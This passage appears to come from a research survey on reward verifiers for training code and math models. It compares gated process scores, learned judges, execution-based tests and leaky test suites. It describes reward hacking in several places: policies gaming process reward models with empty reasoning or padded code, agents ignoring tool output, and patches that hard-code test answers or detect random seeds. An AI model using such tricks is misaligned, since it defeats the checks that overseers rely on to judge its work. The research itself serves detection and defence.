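Fan and colleagues compared the two versions over the first 500 training steps. With simple addition, the process score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the policy's performance on programming problems stagnated. With the gate, the process score rose slowly and performance improved with it. They also tried a softer gate that multiplied P by the share of tests passed, and it did worse than the strict one. A failing program can never outscore a passing one under the soft gate, so the problem is probably again that it rewards the reasoning behind failed programs.

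In the full training run, average accuracy over several programming benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training on tests and format alone, and 58.5% after training with the gated process score. A learned verifier can therefore be useful behind a gate even if it is weak. Given pairs of sound and flawed reasoning that people had checked, this process reward model preferred the sound one only 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

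*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports similar gaming in a different task, writing tests that reveal bugs. When the process reward model's score applied to every attempt, the policy learned to write empty reasoning templates that scored well. The final design counts that score only when the policy's output is correct and its test exposes the bug.

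*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the opposite rule. Its policy solves mathematics problems, and a script compares each final answer with a key. Training uses only the key when a group has both right and wrong answers, and uses the process score when all the answers are wrong. The table compares what each method learns from, excluding the format reward.

| Attempts at one task | Outcome check alone | *ReCode* | *VeriGate* |
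|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | Nothing | Process score | Nothing |
| Some pass | Outcome | Outcome, and process score among those that pass | Outcome |
| All fail | Nothing | Nothing | Process score |

Under *ReCode*'s rule, a policy can game the process score only with programs that pass the tests. *VeriGate* switches the process score off if any answer in the group is correct. A submission's text can therefore affect the reward only when there is no correct answer to compare it with, but the policy can learn from problems it has not yet solved.

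Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on six sets of math problems. The averages below weight each set equally.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer key alone | 24.8% |
| One process score per answer, no key | 10.0% |
| One process score per answer, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| Step-by-step process scores, no key | 21.7% |
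| *VeriGate*: step-by-step process scores, only when all answers fail | 27.8% |

Both kinds of process score did worse than the answer key alone without the gate, and somewhat better with it. The paper's headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from two problem sets on which the model already scored poorly. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters.

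The researchers also found that, across a wide range of cut-offs, wrong answers received high process scores less often with *VeriGate* than with a policy trained without a gate on one process score per answer. The process reward model used in training gave *VeriGate*'s answers an average of 0.20 and the ungated policy's 0.51, although fewer than 2% of either policy's answers were correct. A second process reward model, not used in training, gave *VeriGate*'s answers 0.14 and the ungated policy's 0.03. The ungated policy had apparently learned to score well with one particular verifier.

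When so few answers are correct, most groups contain no correct answers, so the gate alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The way *VeriGate* uses the step scores may matter more. For each step, it adds up the scores from that step to the end of the answer, subtracts the average of these sums over the whole group, and divides by their standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all the sums, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the result, so a model gains nothing from a habit that raises every sum equally.

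This protection is limited. GRPO's usual weighting already cancels a uniform change when each answer has a single score. A habit that appears in only some of the group's answers can still earn a higher weight, which is how a policy would pick it up. The sums also favour answers with more steps. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of an eight-step answer has a sum of 4, compared with 2 for a four-step answer. Padding is a risk because Agrawal and colleagues found that wrong answers with high process scores tended to have more steps than those with low scores.

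### Why using a tool does not ground the score

An LLM judge that can run code may still decide by reading alone. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues gave LLM judges a sandbox containing the simulation program and let them run it on any input before deciding whether to trust the program's answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran the program in only 41.8% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 11 of 50. At the same acceptance rate, 1.4% of the answers Haiku accepted were wrong, while the fixed procedure with targeted tests accepted no wrong answers in that sample. Sonnet also accepted no wrong answers, but its sample was too small to show whether it differed from the fixed procedure.

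Models sometimes call a tool and then ignore what it returns. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, and made the tool return a value different from the one a model would probably remember. Models called the tool but did not use the returned value on 0.67% to 30.43% of questions, and all but two Llama models did so on fewer than 6%. Not calling the tool at all was more common, at 12% to 29%. These models were answering questions, not judging other models' work, but a judge that skipped or ignored its tool would in effect be an execution-free verifier.

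Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call the problem "tool-call hacking" when it arises in training. They studied research agents whose reward depended on a correct final answer and a properly formatted tool call. Such an agent can earn the full reward by searching, ignoring the results and answering from memory. They propose changing the tool's output to see whether the reasoning or the answer changes too.

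The same test works on a judge. If the score is grounded, changing the recorded output from 2.5 to 3 should change the verdict, and changing the comment above the code should not. If the verdict stays the same when the output changes, the judge is not using the tool. If it changes with the comment, the judge is still open to persuasion. Ma and colleagues expect tools that run code to be less vulnerable than search tools, because the effects of running code are easier to observe. Haiku's record suggests that this doesn't hold for a judge that can decide without running anything.

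Ma and colleagues also built the idea into training. Their agent must cite the search results it relies on and loses reward if a citation is missing or refers to a result that doesn't exist. An agent could easily pass that check by citing results it didn't rely on, so the researchers also degrade the cited evidence and reward the agent if it then becomes less likely to call that evidence useful. For models that answer questions about images, *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) rewards both seeking the right evidence and extracting it from the tool's output, but this requires a list of the necessary evidence for each training example.

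Some rewards for tool use don't depend on the tool's output. *ToolRL* (2025) compares the tool names, parameter names and parameter values in a policy's calls with those in a reference answer. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) gives 0.2 for correct format, up to 0.3 for matching tool names and up to 0.5 for matching arguments, and subtracts 0.1 for each extra call. A policy can't raise such a score with persuasive text, since no learned verifier is involved, but the score measures how closely a call matches the reference, not whether the call worked.

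Suppose the reference answer to the median task is one call to a median tool with the list 4, 1, 3, 2. Under the second rule, a policy that calls the right tool with the wrong list earns at least 0.5, even if the tool returns the wrong median. A policy that sorts the list with one tool and averages the two middle numbers with another gets the correct median, 2.5, but earns only 0.1 because neither tool name matches and it made an extra call. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* uses the same scoring function to evaluate the trained models, so its evaluation can't reveal either scoring error.

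## Learned verifiers compared with and without execution

Evidence from running code can make a learned verifier more accurate on ordinary answers and harder to game when a policy trains on its scores. Most direct comparisons of verifiers with and without execution measure only accuracy, but a judge can gain accuracy and still accept more wrong programs, as Llama 3.1 70B did in Moon and colleagues' tests.

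### Choosing among finished patches

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects in which an agent must fix a reported problem. The agent, a model with 32 billion parameters, wrote 26 patches (proposed code changes) for each task. Each verifier picked one patch per task, and hidden tests decided whether it was correct. The agent solved 34.4% of the tasks with a single attempt. At least one of the 26 patches was correct on 64.4% of the tasks, which is the score a perfect verifier would have reached. Later agents do far better, so these results are now useful only for comparing the verifiers.

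The execution-free verifier was a 14-billion-parameter model trained on correct and incorrect attempts to answer "YES" or "NO". Its score was the relative probability of "YES":

s_EF = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

The verifier read the task, the patch and the full record of the agent's work, including thoughts, commands and command output. The researchers also trained versions that read less.

| What the verifier reads | Accuracy on single attempts | Tasks solved by its top choice |
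|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Record without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch alone | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The patch alone determines whether the code is correct, yet hiding the rest of the record lowered performance by 5.2 percentage points. Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on features such as the agent's commentary. The middle row is tersely labeled, but it appears to show that removing only the agent's thoughts lowered performance by 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500. If so, their conclusion is weaker, because most of the record's benefit came from the agent's commands and their output, including the results of any tests it ran. Those results are evidence about the program, although the agent chose what to run.

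The researchers also looked at which parts of the record received the most of the model's attention when it wrongly accepted a patch. In their example, the top two passages were the agent's own claims of success, such as having reproduced the issue and handled edge cases. Attention is only a rough guide to what caused a verdict, and deleting those passages and rescoring the record would have been a more direct test.

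For the execution-based verifier, Jain and colleagues trained a second 32-billion-parameter model to write tests. This testing agent explores the project, reads its existing tests, runs its own drafts and produces a script of ten tests for the reported problem. The verifier also runs the project's regression tests, which check that existing features still work. It keeps only the patches that pass the most regression tests, then scores each by how many of the new tests it passes. Its top choice was correct on 43.7% of tasks, almost the same as for the execution-free verifier.

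The tests' main weakness was that they often couldn't distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests passed on the original faulty code, so they didn't reproduce the problem. Many others failed on the correct patch, mainly because the tests had bugs. On a small share of tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one.

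The two verifiers had different weaknesses, so the researchers combined them:

s_H = s_EB + s_EF, if s_EF is among the n highest for that task

s_H = −∞, otherwise

Here s_EB is the score from the tests, which is a whole number, and s_EF is the learned score, which lies between 0 and 1. A patch that passes eight tests with a learned score of 0.1 therefore ranks above one that passes seven with a learned score of 0.9. The learned score only determines which patches make the top n and breaks ties among them.

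| Verifier | Tasks solved by its top choice |
|---|---|
| Execution-free alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Hybrid with regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Hybrid with new tests from an earlier system, Agentless | 48.8% |
| Hybrid without the top-n filter | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |

Each verifier alone closed about 30% of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection, and the hybrid closed 55%. Most of the hybrid's 7.3-point improvement over tests alone came from breaking ties, since it gained 6.1 points even without the filter. Extra tests were a better use of computing than extra patches. Increasing the number of patches from 16 to 21 raised the hybrid's result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent, which take less computing, raised it to 49.3%.

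All of these are gains in accuracy. The agent had not trained against either verifier, so it had no incentive to claim success more often than usual. The formula suggests that the hybrid would be partly protected if the agent had trained against it. A persuasive record could lift a wrong patch into the top n, and enough such records could push every correct patch out. But within the top n, a patch that passed even one test fewer than another would rank below it, however persuasive its record.

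### The case for scoring without execution

Tests have drawbacks that a learned verifier avoids. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that each task may need its own working environment, and that the signal from tests can be sparse or brittle. A pass/fail result also can't rank two patches that both pass or both fail. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) add that tests taken from real projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the reported problem.

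Their verifier, SWE-RM, computes the same kind of YES/NO score as the one in *R2E-Gym*. It has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, and it learned from about 100,000 records of agents' work. It can read 256,000 tokens at once. Many earlier verifiers could read only 32,000, and with that limit SWE-RM could have scored 12.5% of the records in one test.

The table shows how often each verifier's top choice among 32 attempts was correct on SWE-bench Verified, for three agents. The two DeepSWE verifiers are improved versions of the pair in *R2E-Gym*.

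| Verifier | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, generated tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, generated tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, execution-free | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM, execution-free | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% of the tasks in a single attempt. Selecting among its attempts with generated tests raised that score by at most 0.6 points and in the worst case lowered it, while selecting with SWE-RM raised it by 7.6 points. A well-trained learned verifier can clearly beat model-written tests at choosing among finished attempts.

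SWE-RM still depends on execution, although it runs no code when it scores an attempt. Shum and colleagues labelled its training records by running each task's tests, and the records themselves contain the output of commands the agent ran. SWE-RM may also have learned the tests' mistakes. The researchers dropped tasks on which no attempt had passed, which removes many overly strict tests, but this filter can't catch tests lenient enough to pass wrong patches.

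A verifier's gains in best-of-N selection also didn't predict how well it would work as a training reward. Two early versions of the verifier improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When each supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, the policy improved steadily with the first, but training became unstable and collapsed with the second. The researchers attribute the difference to two properties that best-of-N selection doesn't reveal.

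One is the probability that a correct attempt scores higher than a wrong one, usually called the AUC. For right-or-wrong answers, it equals one minus the selection error that Arunkumar and colleagues used in their audit. The two verifiers differed by 0.095. The other property is calibration. Among attempts that score 0.7, about 70% should be correct. To measure it, the researchers sorted attempts into ten bins by score and computed

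ECE = sum over bins of (share of attempts in the bin) × |share correct − average score|

The expected calibration error (ECE) of the first verifier was about a third of the second's.

A calibrated score can still introduce systematic bias into training, although Shum and colleagues argue that it doesn't. If half of all attempts are correct, a verifier that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but a policy can learn nothing from its scores. Calibration, like a false positive rate, also describes only the attempts that a policy currently makes, so it can worsen during training.

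The main training experiment compared tests alone, SWE-RM alone and a sum of the two. With S as SWE-RM's score, the combined reward was

- 1 + S if the patch passed the tests
- S if it failed them
- S − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish

Policies trained with both SWE-RM and tests reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Training with SWE-RM alone produced faster early progress but weaker results later. The trained policies were also tested on four other sets of tasks.

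| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 tasks, each attempted once, so it would be weak evidence by itself. The combination also led on all four other test sets, by 1.2 to 2.4 points, which makes a small real benefit more likely. The damage from the poorly calibrated verifier is much larger than any of these differences.

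The combined reward resembles the simple sum that Fan and colleagues' policy exploited, and it also makes training rely mainly on the learned score when every attempt fails. Yet Shum and colleagues' policy improved. SWE-RM may be harder to exploit because it learned from the failures of several different agents, or agents' long records may be harder to optimise than short pieces of reasoning.

The combined run produced the best results on hidden tests, so gaming can't have dominated it. The cause of the later weakness of SWE-RM alone is less clear. Shum and colleagues attribute it to inaccuracies in the learned score, but the same weakness would also be the first symptom of a policy exploiting those inaccuracies. They report success rates for these runs but not how often wrong patches earned high scores, so their results can't separate gaming from ordinary noise.

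### Showing a judge what the program did

A simpler way to use execution is to run the program and give the results to a judge along with the code. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a website where people request a program, watch two anonymous models' versions run, try them out and vote. About 4,700 of these votes became BigCodeReward, a benchmark in which a judge must predict whether the voter preferred the first program, the second or neither.

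Fifteen judges made these predictions with the code alone, and again with execution results such as text logs, screenshots and plots. Thirteen became more accurate, by 1.7 to 9.2 points, and two became much less accurate.

| Judge | Code alone | Code and execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
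| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

The 13 judges that improved gained the most on programs that draw diagrams, about 14 points on average. Diagrams are hard to picture from code alone. The two InternVL3 models got worse at judging web pages, games and diagrams but better at judging problem-solving programs, whose output is mostly text, probably because they had trouble interpreting the screenshots.

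Even the best judge disagreed with a third of the votes. Part of the improvement comes from the benchmark's design, because the voters had seen the programs run and execution results gave the judge more of the information behind each vote. The votes also record preferences, which may differ from correctness.

The study doesn't measure gaming, because nobody edited the programs to deceive the judges or trained a policy on their verdicts. Judges that had the execution results could still read the code, including its comments. Researchers would need to repeat Moon and colleagues' edits with and without execution results to find out whether the results make a judge harder to deceive.

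### Tests that a judge only imagines

In an experiment that sounds similar, Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging each Python program, to see whether this would protect the model from the superficial changes described earlier.

In the experiment, the model first read the task and wrote at least three test cases, each with an input and an expected output. The same model then received the task, the program and the test cases, and judged the program. The tests were never run. Instead, the prompt told the model to simulate or reason through what the program would do on each input.

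| | Ordinary prompt | Test-writing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 79.7% | 63.8% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 36.5% | 30.3% |
| Wrong programs accepted with the comment "correct code" | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| Wrong programs accepted with random variable names | 48.2% | 37.7% |

Writing tests made the judge stricter in general, but its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.75%. Comments still influenced its verdicts, but less than before. The comment "correct code" raised acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, and still raised acceptance of correct ones by about 8. Comments describing the wrong task lost most of their effect.

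The remaining bias is not evidence against running the code, because a judge that simulates a program without running it still reads the program's text, which can influence the simulation.

Real execution would not have fixed every problem, because the judge also wrote the expected outputs. A wrong expected output makes a correct program look faulty, which may explain some of the 16-point drop in the share of correct programs accepted. Jain and colleagues' testing agent had the same problem, even though it could run its drafts.

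*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measures more directly how well a judge predicts execution. A judge had to decide whether a new test would pass on a correct patch and fail on a known wrong one. The researchers then ran each approved test on both patches. Of the 61 approvals that this could settle, 30 were wrong.

### Training against judges of web pages

The closest thing to a direct comparison of how well learned verifiers resist gaming comes from web design, where pass/fail tests can't capture whether a page looks good and responds properly. *The Verification Horizon* describes training policies against static judges and against a judge that scores recorded interactions with the page.

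The static approach gives a model screenshots, source code and a checklist that averages 26 items per task. Before training, it looked dependable because it ranked eight models over 671 tasks in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.905 for two versions of the judge. Changing the prompt's strictness or the amount of reasoning did not change the rankings. But the judge agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, and reinforcement learning depends more on individual scores than on the average ranking of a few models.

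During training, the policies learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised the static judges' scores. Moon and colleagues similarly found that eight unused functions made a judge more lenient, but here the policies learned the trick on their own.

The interactive judge works in three stages:

1. A planning model reads the task's criteria and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling.
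2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages.
3. A judge model scores frames from the recording against the criteria.

The planner writes all of its actions at once instead of choosing each one after seeing the last result. The researchers chose this design because an agent that decides step by step costs more and can compound its own errors. But the planner can't react to anything unexpected, and the judge gets no evidence about features the planner never tries.

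With the interactive judge as the reward, the policy reached higher test scores than with either static judge, and the length of its code stayed stable. The paper presents these results as curves without numerical values, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It also doesn't specify which scorer produced the test scores. If it was the interactive judge, the comparison favored the policy trained on that judge. The stable length is better evidence because it is measured without a judge.

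*The Verification Horizon* attributes the result to a reward that comes from the page's behaviour and not from its source code. But by the paper's own description, the judge in the third stage receives the source code along with the recording, so the invariance argument doesn't apply and padding the code could still influence the score. The recorded behaviour may have outweighed the code in the judge's decisions, or the policy might have found the weakness with more training. The paper doesn't report a run with the same recordings but no source code, which would help to settle this.

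The researchers also used the interactive judge to train a model. The model wrote four pages for each task, and they trained it on the ones the judge preferred. Its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1,509 to 1,545. The human evaluation is the stronger evidence, because the interactive judge also appears to supply the benchmark ratings, and repeated runs of the pipeline with the same model gave ratings up to 30 points apart. Neither result includes a comparison with pages that a static judge had selected.

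A policy can also game a learned judge that is used alongside a check of real actions. In *Gaia2* (2026), researchers trained an agent on a verifier that checks its tool calls and uses an LLM judge for the parts where wording can vary. On search tasks that needed only one action to write the result, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex strings of code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. The tool calls were real, but the judge still had to read text that the agent had written. Adding a check on the style of the content stopped this exploit in later runs.

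Other interactive judges also read the code. *GLM-5* (2026) describes one that first checks whether a web project builds and runs, then has an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 click through it, inspect the terminal output and read the source. *WebDevJudge* (2025) tested judges on both static code and interactive pages, and found that they could not effectively replace human evaluation in either setting.

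*RefCraft* (2026) describes a benchmark whose judge doesn't see the submitted page's source code. The evaluator opens the page in its own browser, takes screenshots of it in several states and measures its layout at different widths, rather than relying on the views the agent inspected while working. The judge receives these screenshots and measurements, and must write down what the task required, what it observed and how they differ before giving a rating. Code that doesn't change the screenshots or measurements can't affect the rating. The agent could still try to persuade the judge through the page's text, but anyone who used the page could also see a claim that is visible in a screenshot.

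## Wrong programs that pass the tests

A program that is right on the test inputs but wrong on others still earns a full score. Adding tests catches more of these programs, but each new test may also reject correct programs.

### The arithmetic of test coverage

Suppose a median program removes repeated numbers before sorting. On the list 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 it returns 2, although the median is 1. If this fault changes the result on 10% of the lists that a test generator produces, the program passes each random test with probability 0.9. It passes 20 of them with probability

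0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

Selection and training both give wrong programs many chances. If a policy writes 16 programs of this kind and they fail independently of one another, at least one passes with probability

1 − (1 − 0.12)^16 ≈ 0.87

The first probability falls below 1% after 44 tests, and the second after 70. Catching rarer faults takes many more tests, since a program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 70 tests about half the time.

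This probability assumes that the programs pass or fail independently. If all 16 had the same fault and faced the same 20 tests, they would pass or fail together, and the probability would drop back to 12%. But if those tests missed the fault, every program with it would get a full score throughout training.

No number of tests would expose the fault if the generator's lists never contained repeated numbers.

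### Stored answers and fresh inputs

Fixed tests that the policy can read are much weaker than this arithmetic suggests, because a program can pass 70 tests, for example, by looking up the expected answers in a table of 70 entries.

Shreshth Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes wrong programs that pass their tests. Rajan had a model attack a benchmark of software tasks. One passing patch was supposed to rewrite queries but only contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments the tests tried. A coding agent that had not been told to cheat produced a similar patch, which ended up in a public training set. It passed the tests by checking for their random seeds and returning answers from a table.

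Hiding the final tests keeps a policy from fitting its program to them directly, but the policy can still overfit to the tests it can see. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed agent records and found such overfitting in 30% of attempts. Those attempts passed the final tests 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, though harder tasks might explain both the overfitting and the lower pass rate.

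Showing the agent more tests only partly solves the problem. *SpecBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents received increasingly demanding visible tests, including tests that combine several features, while the held-out tests stayed the same. The extra tests helped where the agent could already write the code but lacked feedback. On several tasks, the gap between visible and held-out results barely changed, and where the features were hard to combine correctly, the extra tests could make things worse.

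A grader can instead generate new inputs each time it runs. A stored table then fails, because its author could not have known the inputs. New inputs also help catch unintentional bugs. If the program that removes repeated numbers passes 20 fixed tests, it scores 1 every time it appears in training. If the grader generates 20 new lists each time, that program scores 0.12 on average, while a correct program always scores 1.

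Testing on unseen inputs requires a way to compute the right answers, such as a trusted reference program. The inputs must also be unpredictable. In one scientific task in Rajan's audit, the grader generated its data from a fixed seed, and a submission passed by generating the same data again. The benchmark's maintainers have since fixed the problem.

### How often tests accept wrong fixes

Many training tasks for coding agents come from real software projects. Each task pairs a reported problem, called an issue, with the tests that developers added when they fixed it. Before including a task, collectors typically check that the original code fails the tests and that the developers' own fix, the reference fix, passes them. This check doesn't include any wrong patches, so it can't show whether the tests would accept one.

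Rajan tried to find such patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A model was given the issue, the tests and the start of the reference fix, and proposed up to three patches per task meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. For the patches that passed, another model wrote scripts that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with those of the reference fix. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix.

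| Attacking model | Different on any input | Different on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends heavily on the attacker as well as the tests. The last column is safer to use because a patch that differs from the reference fix elsewhere may be a valid alternative. An earlier version of the audit gave a rate of 28.6%, but on three of its 14 "hackable" tasks, the only patches that passed were the correct fix. Gupta and Joshi, among others, still quote figures from that version.

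An attack measures what the tests would allow, but agents that are only trying to solve the task exploit much less of it. Rajan also examined 873 patches from the data used to fine-tune an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests and none of which was identical to the reference fix. On a case described in the issue, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix, and a model that reviewed these differences judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The corresponding figures for two other training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person labelled any of these cases, and the models that reviewed the first set disagreed, putting its rate anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5%.

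Two other audits suggest that the problem is larger. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,854 different passing patches that a 9-billion-parameter model had written for tasks in SWE-Gym, a widely used training set. At least 26.1% were wrong because they changed behaviour that the reference fix had preserved from the original code. The researchers could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct. Two of them checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, and one agreed with the verdict on 10 while the other agreed on 12. The results may differ from Rajan's partly because this audit looked for any damage to existing behaviour, while Rajan's review concentrated on the issue itself.

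Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, had an agent write plausible wrong patches for 17,861 tasks from three collections and run them through the grader used in training. On 5,351 of the tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned a full score.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Stricter tests can catch more wrong programs, but they can also reject correct ones. Suppose each new test has a 1% chance of requiring something that the task doesn't. A suite of 20 tests then has an 18% chance of containing at least one such requirement, and a suite of 70 has a 51% chance. For example, a test might require a particular error message for an empty list. If the policy was never shown that message, its program would fail even if it were otherwise correct.

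Tests written by models are often worse than this. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the new tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the reference fix. Running every new test on the reference fix catches these cases with little computation, but this check can't catch a test that accepts the reference fix and rejects other correct fixes.

Zhang and colleagues searched SWE-Gym for tests that reject correct patches. Two models read each check in the tests and flagged any that might do so. Coding agents then wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the flagged detail, and ran the tests on them. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable alternative. In one, the test relied on a private function that wasn't mentioned in the issue. The true share may be lower, because the two human checkers both agreed with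 the models on only 33 of 45 flagged checks.

The Qwen Team uses an agent to screen for such mismatches on a larger scale. The agent explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests, then judges whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instructions ask for. It has found, for example, instructions that refer to a private chat and tests that require a spelling mistake from the original code.

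The second question is harder, because the agent has to work out from the source code which behaviour the tests cover. The team compared the agent's answers with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The best scores were about 95 for clarity and 81 for the match between tests and instructions. To reach 81, the team had to show the agent the reference fix and examples of earlier judgements.

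Both teams found that tasks a model never solves are often faulty rather than hard. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those the 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. On one such task, adding a sentence to the issue that stated the missing requirement raised the model's successes from none to seven out of eight.

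### Random errors and exploitable ones

The effect of these errors on training depends on their pattern as well as their frequency. The theory is clearest for random errors, which shrink the average difference in score between correct and wrong answers to

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues predict that the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. As long as J stays positive, they expect more errors only to slow the improvement. According to Gupta and Joshi, the team's experiments on Python programming mostly agree with this, but false positives did more damage than false negatives. At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

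J is an average, so it doesn't show whether the wrong programs that pass the tests have something in common that a policy could learn. A weak test suite that accepts every correct program and 30% of wrong ones still has a J of 0.7, which makes it look harmless.

Egashira and colleagues built checkers for their arithmetic tasks that accepted wrong answers containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start, multiplied by how much better those answers scored than its others. Using a perfect checker every tenth step turned a stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using one every second step.

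Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to resolve several apparent contradictions between studies. Researchers who concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough had mostly flipped scores at random, while those who concluded that noisy data is destructive had used wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. Flipping the scores on 40% of questions made one model only about four points worse on a set of competition problems, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

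Real test suites fall between these cases. Their errors are not random, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. Whether a policy can exploit them depends on whether the wrong programs share a pattern that it can find and repeat. Gupta and Joshi's category of errors that a policy "cannot exploit" partly describes how training turned out, so a developer can't simply look up a new test suite's category.

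### Training on leaky and repaired tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested the effect of natural errors, preregistering the main comparison and its threshold before any data existed. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 per task. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems in ten runs of 400 steps, five rewarded with the original tests and five with the extended tests.

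The average training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, partly because they accepted wrong programs. The policy trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points worse on problems not used in training, as graded by extended tests. The upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

This is good evidence that the leaky tests did little damage in these runs, but both versions of training improved the model by only about two points on average. A loss of 0.75 points would have been more than a third of that improvement.

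The policy did not appear to learn to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests stayed flat at about 15%. In the case that gave rewards most often, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. Runs of 800 steps showed no growth in exploitation, although there was too little data on one of the two models tested to rule it out.

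Errors in the extended tests caused some of the apparent false positives. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed these tests and found that only 48% were clearly wrong. The rest included correct programs that a faulty test rejected and programs that ran out of time.

A check before training predicted which problems would lead to rewards for wrong programs. For each problem, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extended tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded programs during training. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would have removed about half of the rewards for wrong programs.

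Results on short coding problems may not hold for longer ones. Zhang cites a measurement on long coding tasks in which the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests grew by 28 points for each tenfold increase in code size. Gupta and Joshi found no study of how verifier errors affect training on such tasks, but their search ended in September 2026, and two appeared in the following two months.

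In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on 4,889 software tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong patch, once with the original tests and once with strengthened ones. The model trained on the stronger tests did better at every step they compared. It solved 59.1% of the held-out tasks after 200 steps, while the other model reached at most 55.5% in 350 steps. It also appeared to master fewer of its training tasks, 29.0% compared with 40.9% after 250 steps, because wrong patches no longer passed.

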